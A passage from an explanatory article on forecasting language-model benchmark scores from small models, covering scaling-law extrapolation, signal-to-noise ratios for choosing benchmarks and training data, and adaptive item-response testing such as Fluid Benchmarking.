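The study's headline result, in the first row, is a relative error of 0.05%, the lowest of the four. On Emoji Movie, where models name a film from a string of emoji, the problem-by-problem forecast was 19% too high. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, a much smaller increase than OpenAI's. Even so, forecasting pass rates below 0.4% this closely would be impossible with one attempt per problem on a test of ordinary length.

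Some tasks remained unpredictable despite better measurement. Of eight BIG-Bench tasks that require models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, five improved at an accelerating rate as models grew, which the formula does not allow. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes to fit a curve to. Hu and colleagues show mathematically that needing several reasoning steps cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall improvement. They suggest that a network may contain several ways of solving a task, with a faster-improving one eventually taking over. Their evidence is that a curve for two such mechanisms fits the results better, but more flexible curves usually do.

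The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how close the small models are to the target in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller and less trained versions of the open Pythia models to predict the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's pass rate on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When the fit included only weaker models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

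### Giving small models part of the solution

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute because a weak model may need many attempts to produce a correct answer. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used less compute by making the problems easier by a controlled amount. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they mixed its next-token predictions with those of a stronger model. They then fitted a single curve to accuracy as a function of training compute and the amount of help, and used it to predict a larger model's accuracy with no help.

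They tried this on Delphi, a set of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They fitted the curve to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, using predictions mixed with a stronger model's, and forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times more compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the model's actual score of 25.9%. A curve fitted to the same small models' ordinary scores gave a forecast that was 13 points too low. Across Delphi and several families of released models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

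The ordinary curve is a weak baseline here because scores near zero barely constrain it. When fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that a larger one would score almost 100% on competition mathematics, but that model scored 12%. The hinted forecasts also needed several training runs at each model size. With a single run, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method works only if the ability to use a hint improves in step with the ability to answer without one.

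When models score near zero, the choice of which metric to forecast can change how they rank. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam by their average pass rate, then by how many questions they solved at least once in 50 attempts. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. A model that occasionally solves each of many questions may be better or worse than one that often solves a few, depending on whether its users can try repeatedly.

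### Where multiple-choice scores lose predictability

PassUntil does not suit multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced another problem with these tests by following each step of the scoring for five model families on twelve benchmarks.

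The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. Exponentiating gives the probability itself. The scoring program then ignores everything except the listed options and divides the right option's probability by the total for all of them. At this step the wrong options begin to affect the score. Accuracy and the Brier score both depend on the resulting shares. A made-up question with four options shows how a larger model can lose ground:

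| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of right option | 2% | 4% |
| Probabilities of wrong options | 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 6%, 1%, 1% |
| Right option's share | 50% | 33% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Point for accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is twice as likely to write the right answer, but one wrong option has gained even more.

For each benchmark question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between training compute and score across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities left this figure unchanged, because it keeps the models in the same order. When the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to all the answer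 options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting these shares to Brier scores made little difference, but converting them to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

Part of the final drop comes from right-or-wrong marking. Even if every model below a certain size fails a question and every larger one passes it, the correlation between the result and the models' rank in compute cannot be much above 0.87. It falls below 0.75 if fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of the models pass. Right-or-wrong marking does not explain the earlier fall from 90% to 40%, because the scores are still continuous at that stage. So the Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps look gradual, does not make multiple-choice results much easier to forecast.

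Averaging over many questions helps less than one might expect, because shifts of probability between wrong options need not cancel out. Such a shift changes accuracy only when one of those options was competing with the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. These probabilities tend to rise with that of the right option, but they can differ by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right option.

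### Forecasting in two steps

Forecasters often predict a loss first and then convert it to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used these two formulas:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the task loss, the negative log-probability of the right answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The remaining letters are constants fitted separately for each task. The first formula predicts the loss of a larger model, and the second converts that loss to accuracy using an S-shaped curve.

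Bhagia and colleagues fitted the constants to 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four of eight tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 points of the actual scores. Over all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, with relative errors of about 17%. Tasks with noisier results were generally harder to forecast.

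For their MMLU forecast, Bhagia and colleagues had models choose the answer whose full text was most probable, because small models cannot reliably choose by letter. That skill appears only at several billion parameters, so the researchers could not have used their small models in the same way to forecast scores on the usual lettered version.

They also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account, since Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation suggests it might work better. It improved the forecasts for some tasks but raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to 18.3% for the smaller target model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* had more success with measures calculated from expert solutions to the target task. These predicted accuracy about 18 times further into a training run with a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for ordinary loss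 and 5.5 for compute.

Predicting in two steps can also compound errors. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy directly from compute with a formula much like OpenAI's, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. Their average error on 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, and they found this direct approach extrapolated better than two steps. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors above 30 points when they skipped the loss.

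How far each study extrapolated may explain much of the disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores for models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, while Bhagia and colleagues' targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted only models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their results show that accuracy is predictable once it has begun to rise, but are little help in predicting when the rise will start.

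### How often the forecasts fail

Forecasts that work on a dozen well-known benchmarks may not work on others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and performance on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores changed direction, jumped, varied erratically, showed no trend or got worse as loss improved.

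The 39% depends on a strict definition. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted S-shaped improvement as a failure because it is difficult to extrapolate, although Bhagia and colleagues' second formula describes exactly that shape. Other methods might therefore predict some of the tasks counted as failures.

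A forecasting formula that worked in one laboratory may need checking again after a change that looks minor. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could also change which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

Some forecasting errors may come from poorly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They varied training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best result at each size. They could see no scaling law with 4 combinations of settings per size, could not estimate one reliably with 16, and obtained an accurate one with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than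 large ones, so a developer who tries few combinations may mistake bad settings for lack of ability. The study covers loss rather than test scores, and small errors in the fitted loss still add up when forecasting for much larger models.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws.

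### Models with heavy post-training

Many of these forecasts are for models straight after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to continue text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems, and this post-training can greatly raise scores without more pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated the scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of forecasting one score. Using about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores after post-training, so about 98% of models should score below the curve.

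At 10^24 operations, the curve gave 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. To test whether such limits hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to models from one period and checked them on models from the next. The curves were meant to have 98% of models below them, and on four of six benchmarks the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of that target.

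These checks cover later models but not larger ones, because Zhang and colleagues compared the two periods only at levels of compute found in both. Accounting for compute also helped only modestly. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in the share of models below the curve was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat limit that ignored compute.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Models with only pretraining came close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but fell far below it on MATH and IFEval. A forecast based on pretraining alone is therefore a reasonable guide to a finished model's score on a knowledge test, but it can badly underestimate the model's math score.

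Forecasts for post-trained models are still possible if the small and large models had similar post-training. Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted results on competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam within such model families, though they caution that the released families were not designed as controlled experiments. If a developer changes its post-training method, forecasts from the old small models may no longer be accurate, and the developer may have to apply the new method to small models before forecasting again.

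## Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

Developers choosing between two collections of training text often need to know only which would produce the better large model, not the exact score it would get. They usually train a small model on each, test both and pick the data that produced the higher score. This works only if the benchmark ranks small models in the same order as large ones, and some benchmarks do this much more reliably than others. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to identify the more reliable benchmarks without using much compute.

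### Ranking training data with small models

Much of their evidence comes from DataDecide, an earlier project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where most of them work. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 corpora, or collections of training text. Some came from different sources, while others were versions of the same corpus with, for example, the computer code removed or a stricter quality filter. For each corpus, the project trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It used three random seeds for each size, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, making 1,050 models in total. Developers normally never learn how the data they rejected would have performed in a large model, but DataDecide trained its largest models on every corpus.

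Magnusson and colleagues measured decision accuracy, the share of corpus pairs that rank in the same order with the small models as with the 1-billion-parameter models. The 25 corpora make 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half right. Ranking the corpora by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests got about 80% right. Eight ways of extrapolating scaling laws from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

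The tests differed greatly in how much compute they needed to rank models reliably. ARC Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, gave useful rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest models used. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, ranked models little better than chance until the compute was close to that of the largest models.

To find out why, Heineman and colleagues took DataDecide models with at least 60 million parameters and added others with up to 32 billion. They tested 465 models in total on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

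### Signal, noise and their ratio

A benchmark can rank models badly because their scores are too close together or because each score fluctuates too much. Heineman and colleagues measured the two problems separately:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / mean score

The signal is how much scores differ between models trained with similar amounts of compute. The noise is how much scores vary between checkpoints, the saved states of a single model during training. This variation can be noticeable even when training is almost finished. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one model size, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

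Retraining a model several times would measure noise more directly, but it takes a lot of compute. Heineman and colleagues did this as a check, training ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Variation between checkpoints is therefore a reasonable substitute, and measuring it requires no extra training.

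Two made-up tests show why the spread of scores is not enough:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 40 to 50 | 30 to 50 |
| Mean score | 45 | 40 |
| Standard deviation over checkpoints | 0.5 | 2 |
| Signal | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 20 | 10 |

Test B spreads the models over twice as many points, but its scores fluctuate four times as much. Suppose the true scores of two models differ by a tenth of the range, which is 1 point on Test A and 2 points on Test B. If the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, a single comparison will put the models in the wrong order about 8% of the time on Test A and 24% of the time on Test B.

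This definition of signal depends only on the best and worst models. If models trained on 24 corpora scored almost the same and a model trained on another scored terribly, the signal would be large, but the benchmark wouldn't help choose among the 24 corpora. Heineman and colleagues tried about 20 other measures of spread, and the ordinary standard deviation worked almost as well. They kept the measure that best predicted decision accuracy, which probably makes their main result look slightly stronger than it would on new data.

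### What the ratio predicts

Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio of the small models explained about 63% of the variance in decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone explained much. At 300 million parameters, for example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal, but CommonsenseQA had about 2.5 times as much noise. Models with 150 million parameters ordered 89% of the corpus pairs correctly on MMLU and 69% on CommonsenseQA.

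Noise also matters for forecasting exact scores. Heineman and colleagues used small models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's results, with the same two-step formulas as Bhagia and colleagues. The noise in the large model's last 30 checkpoints explained about 43% of the variance in forecast error across tasks. If a score moves by 2 points between checkpoints, a forecast within half a point is partly due to luck.

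A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio also depends on the size of the models. As model size increased from about 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the ratio fell from 40 to 8 for HellaSwag and from 8.7 to 2.0 for SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning. These tests were becoming too easy to separate the models well. For a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion. Ai2 had not trained 25 versions of these larger models, so it measured signal using publicly available models with similar training compute, at least eight at each size.

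These correlations do not prove that raising a benchmark's ratio improves decisions, so Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of raising it.

### Dropping noisy subtasks

MMLU has 57 subtasks, one per academic subject. Heineman and colleagues ranked them by signal-to-noise ratio and added them to a new test one at a time, starting with the best. With 16 subtasks, the new test had a higher ratio than the full MMLU, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. Ai2's *Signal and Noise*, a web summary of the study, also reports a 32% reduction in forecast error. On AutoBencher, a test that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, the best six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points.

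These gains are probably optimistic. According to Ai2, the researchers calculated the ratios with 1-billion-parameter models, the same size whose ranking they wanted to predict, but a developer would have to choose the subtasks before training models that large. The calculation also compares small and large models on the same 16 subjects, so it does not show that those subjects predict the ranking on all of MMLU.

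Some subtasks may be noisy because they are badly made. An earlier check of MMLU found 20 subtasks with errors in at least 5% of their questions, and 10 of these were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. About 7 would be expected there by chance, so the ratio is at best a weak detector of faulty questions.

A larger benchmark can be noisier than a smaller one. AutoBencher had about 33,000 questions, but its scores fluctuated more between checkpoints than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy. Adding questions reduces sampling error, but a model's real performance on those questions still changes during training. For some benchmarks, the benefit of adding questions began to level off after about 1,000.

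### Averaging checkpoints

A simpler remedy is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging five checkpoints divides their standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. On Test B, that would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to 22.

The real gains were mostly smaller. Heineman and colleagues used 60-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models, scoring both by the probability they gave to correct answers. Averaging the checkpoints of both sizes raised the decision accuracy of the combined 30-task score from 68.9% to 71.3%. For most individual tests, decision accuracy changed by less than a point, and for a few it fell slightly. With the usual metrics, such as accuracy, the combined score's decision accuracy rose much more, from 62% to 77%.

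Averaging also reduced forecast error on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points on GSM8K but rose from 7.7 to 8.9 on HumanEval. One reason for the mixed results is that averaging removes only the variation between checkpoints. It can't correct for an unlucky starting point that makes all of a training run's checkpoints worse.

At almost every stage of training, a moving average also predicted the final ranking of models better than a single checkpoint did. This could help a developer decide which runs to stop early. Unlike dropping subtasks, averaging leaves the content of the test unchanged.

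### Replacing accuracy with a probability

The third remedy had the largest effect. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy and similar metrics with bits per byte, the probability-based loss that Bhagia and colleagues had used in their forecasts. This loss can distinguish even between small models that never solve a problem.

The table compares the usual metric with bits per byte. The ratios are for 1-billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy measures how well results from 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking of those larger models. Minerva MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MBPP contains short Python problems.

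| Benchmark | Ratio, usual metric | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 69% | 66% |

The tests that were too hard for small models gained most. Heineman and colleagues report better decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and lower forecast error on 73%. CommonsenseQA is an exception, because although its signal-to-noise ratio rose almost eightfold, its decision accuracy fell slightly.

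But changing the metric also changes what the small models are used to predict. The 90% for Minerva MATH measures how well bits per byte in small models predicted bits per byte in large ones, while a developer is more likely to care whether the large model will solve the problems. Magnusson and colleagues had tested this harder prediction, using the probability of the correct answer in small models to predict accuracy in large ones. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on HumanEval and MBPP. On two mathematics benchmarks, it stayed near chance unless they also scored the large models by probability, which raised it above 80%.

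This may be because the 1-billion-parameter models solved so few mathematics problems that luck largely determined their ranking. In that case, no measure could have predicted the ranking well, and the failure is little evidence about probability as a metric. But the developer still has no evidence that the corpus with the better bits per byte will lead to more correct answers.

### Hugging Face's selection in nine languages

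A year before the Ai2 study, the AI company Hugging Face faced a similar problem when it wanted to compare training data in other languages, such as Thai, Swahili and Telugu. Many of the available tests in these languages were poor machine translations or too hard for small models. *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes how Hugging Face's researchers collected 185 tasks in nine languages and reduced them to a suite of 96, called FineTasks. They trained 49 models, and the process took 73,000 hours of GPU time.

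They judged each task by four criteria:

- Scores had to rise steadily during training, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.5 between training step and score.
- Noise had to be low, with a mean score more than 20 times the standard deviation between runs with different seeds.
- The best model had to score above random guessing.
- The ranking of the models had to stay similar from one checkpoint to the next.

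Hugging Face also uses the term signal-to-noise ratio, but it divides the mean score by the noise, while Heineman and colleagues divide the gap between models. If every model scored between 45.0 and 45.2 on a test with a standard deviation of 0.5, the Hugging Face ratio would be about 90 and the test would pass easily. The ratio used by Heineman and colleagues would be only 0.4, because the test could not separate the models. FineTasks relies on its check for a stable ranking to catch such cases.

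The researchers also used judgment in selecting tasks. They wanted a range of abilities in each language, and they accepted noisier tasks where models had to write an answer. They found no reasoning task in Thai that was good enough. A task that worked in one language did not always work in another. XNLI, a natural-language inference task, met the criteria in six languages but failed in Chinese, where the researchers tried four versions before finding a reliable one, which was the only version written by native speakers.

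They could not check whether rankings after 30 billion tokens of training would still hold after 300 billion, and treated stability over the shorter period as a necessary condition. DataDecide tests this more directly, at least across model sizes. MultiSynt, a public dashboard of training runs in four European languages, now lets users show only the tasks that meet similar criteria.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

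Even a good test can give different results depending on how researchers run it. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) applied three of the FineTasks criteria to evaluation setups, which include choices such as the metric, prompt wording and number of worked examples. They used 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, and 26 models with 2 billion parameters each.

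In one case, six Norwegian training corpora were ranked under two plausible setups. The two rankings agreed on the order of only 3 of the 15 pairs (a Kendall's τ correlation of −0.6), and the corpus that came first under one setup came last under the other.

Qian and colleagues then compared setups that differed in only one choice. For the 2-billion-parameter models, scoring by the probability of the correct answer worked better than the alternative metrics in 93% of comparisons, and giving five worked examples worked better than giving none in 70%. Asking models to complete the full text of an answer worked better than asking for a letter. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, a review of a competition on testing models early in training, reports the same effect on MMLU.

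For three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probability metric won only 63% of comparisons, while accuracy's share rose from 6% to 37%. Qian and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive because they had so few large models. It agrees with DataDecide, where accuracy tended to overtake probability once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target model's compute. A metric that works well early in a project may therefore need replacing later.

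Measures based on worked solutions, which had improved forecasts of accuracy, can also help rank training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* tested this on the 25 DataDecide corpora, using solutions written by a larger model. The best measure was how often a small model's top five predictions included the solution's next token, with more weight on common tokens. It reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute, while ordinary test scores needed roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well. The researchers picked this measure from 80 candidates after seeing the results, so a new set of corpora would be a fairer test.

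Choosing a better benchmark cannot fix a comparison distorted by training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), dataset rankings from small models trained at standard learning rates agreed only moderately with those from large models, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Lowering the small models' learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, raised the correlation above 0.92.

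### When a clean signal misleads

Decision accuracy treats the large models' scores on the same benchmark as the truth. A test that accidentally rewarded long answers could therefore have a high signal-to-noise ratio and near-perfect decision accuracy if the same corpora led both small and large models to write long answers. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup could likewise meet their criteria while measuring only a narrow ability.

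ARC Easy may be a reliable but narrow test. It was among the best benchmarks for choosing between the DataDecide corpora, but Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that biology questions dominate it. A corpus rich in biology could get the highest total score even if the model trained on it was weaker in physics and geography. They recommend reporting how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark alongside its accuracy. Dropping subtasks can make this problem worse, because the subjects with the least noisy scores may not be the most important.

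Selecting benchmarks this way also tends to favour abilities that current models already have. All these methods would reject a task on which every model is still guessing, because it has no useful signal. Hugging Face left out tasks that models learn late in training, including many in mathematics, because they were not useful for early comparisons. That is reasonable for choosing data in the short term, but a developer who kept the same suite for years could miss the start of a new ability. The 500 mathematics problems that barely separated models at 1.5 billion parameters would have been easy to discard, but they became useful at 7 billion.

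Nearly all this evidence comes from base models, which have had only pretraining, and the decision-accuracy results from Ai2 stop at 1 billion parameters. The most capable systems in 2026 work as agents on long tasks, where results can also vary between attempts by the same finished model. Outsiders usually can't calculate checkpoint noise for these systems because they have access only to the released version. They could measure noise across repeated attempts instead, but none of these studies tested whether a signal-to-noise ratio calculated that way would identify the benchmarks that lead to better decisions.

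## Choosing the questions that suit each model

Dropping noisy subtasks still gives every model the same test, and no fixed set of questions suits both a model early in training, which can answer only the easiest, and a strong one, which misses only the hardest. Computerised adaptive testing, which education researchers developed for human exams, uses each answer to choose the next question. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* and called their version Fluid Benchmarking.

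### How an adaptive test runs

Testing a new model this way requires an estimated difficulty and slope for every question. To estimate these, Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item response model to the answers of 102 earlier models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. They fitted each of the leaderboard's six benchmarks separately and left out the models they planned to test and their close relatives.

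The new model starts with an estimated ability of 0, the middle of the scale. At each step, a program uses the formula a²P(1 − P) to calculate how much information each unused question would give at the current estimate. It gives the model the most informative question, then re-estimates the model's ability from all the answers so far.

One correct answer is consistent with any high ability, however extreme. The program therefore also needs a prior, an assumption about how abilities are distributed before any answers come in. With a standard normal prior, the most probable ability is the value of θ that solves

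θ = Σ a(u − P)

The sum runs over the questions answered so far, and u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows a short run with six made-up questions, and its last four columns give the information each question would provide at the model's estimated ability.

| Question | Difficulty | Slope | At 0 | At 0.49 | At 0.95 | At 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
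| B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.56 | used | used | used |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 | used | used |
| E | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.75 | used |
| F | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The model answers question B first and gets it right, which raises its estimated ability to 0.49. Question C is now the closest in difficulty, but its shallow slope makes it nearly useless, so the program picks D. The model gets D right, which raises the estimate to 0.95, then gets E wrong, which lowers it to 0.76. Over the three questions, the standard error of the estimate falls from 1 to about 0.62.

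The model has answered two of three questions correctly, but a much weaker model could do the same on easier questions. Accuracy is therefore no longer comparable between models, and the test reports ability instead.

### Predicting the full score from 100 questions

An earlier paper on shortening tests, *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), instead aimed to predict the accuracy a model would get on a whole benchmark. It used an item response model to group questions that had similar difficulty and drew on similar abilities, then picked one question from each of 100 groups. A model's answers to these 100 questions, weighted by group size, give a first estimate of its accuracy. The item response model then improves the estimate by predicting how the model would do on all the other questions.

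On MMLU, the predictions for newly released models were off by 1.9 points on average, which is accurate enough for a rough comparison at under 1% of the cost of the full test. But a later checkpoint that gains 1 point on the full test could easily get a lower predicted score than the earlier one. Even a perfect prediction would only match accuracy on the full test, so it would be flat wherever accuracy is flat. Fluid Benchmarking is instead designed to measure ability as precisely as possible, whether or not the result matches the full score.

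Predicting the full score may not require an item response model. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) got smaller errors with a general-purpose regression method, except when they had very little data from earlier models.

### Results during training

Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 checkpoints of each. They compared it with random questions scored by accuracy and with random questions scored by ability, on three measures:

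- Rank distance shows how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its accuracy rank on another that tests a similar ability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. Lower is better.
- Variation is the total movement of the score between checkpoints, up and down, divided by the net change over training. Lower is better.
- Steadiness is the rank correlation between training progress and score. It equals 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint.

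| Questions per benchmark | Method | Rank distance | Variation | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Random, ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 50 | Random, accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| 50 | Random, ability | 11.1 | 15.7 | 0.69 |
| 50 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.8 | 6.5 | 0.86 |
| 500 | Random, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
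| 500 | Random, ability | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |
| All | Accuracy | 9.1 | 23.8 | 0.85 |

With only 50 questions per benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking did slightly better than full-benchmark accuracy on rank distance and steadiness, and much better on variation. Most of the improvement in rank distance came from scoring by ability, and most of the reduction in variation came from choosing questions adaptively.

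The variation figures call for some caution because accuracy appears to vary more on the full benchmarks than on 500 random questions, even though more questions should reduce sampling error. A likely reason is that the measure divides by net change, so a model that finishes close to where it started can get a very large value. The advantage of adaptive selection appears at every test length, but its exact size is less certain.

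Two earlier methods based on item response models, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, did nearly as well as Fluid Benchmarking on rank distance. They scored 9.8 and 8.7, compared with 8.7 and 8.6 for Fluid Benchmarking with the same numbers of questions. But their variation was much higher, at 30.5 and 17.9, compared with 6.1 and 5.5 for Fluid Benchmarking. The tinyBenchmarks selection was less stable than 100 random questions, which had a variation of 19.8. Madaan and colleagues had already criticised item response methods for this instability. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that it came from giving every model the same questions.

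The benefit late in training was clearest for OLMo2-7B, an open model from Ai2, on 500 HellaSwag questions. During the last 30% of training, its accuracy fluctuated around the same level while its estimated ability kept rising. Over the whole run, steadiness was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for ability. By the end, most HellaSwag questions were easy for the model, so a random selection contained few that could still show improvement.

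### When another question adds almost nothing

Adaptive tests gain less from each additional question because they use the best ones first. In the six-question example, the third question gave 0.75 units of information, but the best remaining question would give only 0.14. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect on AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 prompts meant to make models behave unsafely. Rankings from six adaptively chosen prompts had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those from the full test, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. Random selection had caught up by about 50 prompts. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, random selection did as well as adaptive selection almost from the start.

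Longer tests also run into a limit that no method of selection removes. Information adds up fully only if questions are independent once ability is taken into account. A model that is unusually good at geometry will do better than its overall mathematical ability predicts on every geometry question, so the tenth such question reveals less than the first. Let ρ be the average correlation between these departures from the model's expected results. If all questions carry equal information and every pair has the same correlation, n questions are worth only

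n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ at just 0.001, 100 questions are worth 91 independent ones, 1,000 are worth 500, and 10,000 are worth 909. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 questions reduces the standard error by about 26%, compared with 68% if the questions were independent. At 10,000 questions, one more adds less than a hundredth of an independent question.

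A developer can ask fewer questions by ending the test once the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. When Hofmann and colleagues tried this with an earlier OLMo model on HellaSwag, the test needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule for finished models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, after estimating question parameters from more than 3,000 models. Their tests needed 30 to 89 questions per benchmark on average. On HellaSwag, ability estimates from 41 questions differed by an average of 0.16 units from those based on the full set of 5,600.

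That result shows that the short test agrees with the long one, not that either measures the right ability. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that questions are independent, so the test may stop too early if the most informative questions cover the same topic.

### Difficulty estimated on older models

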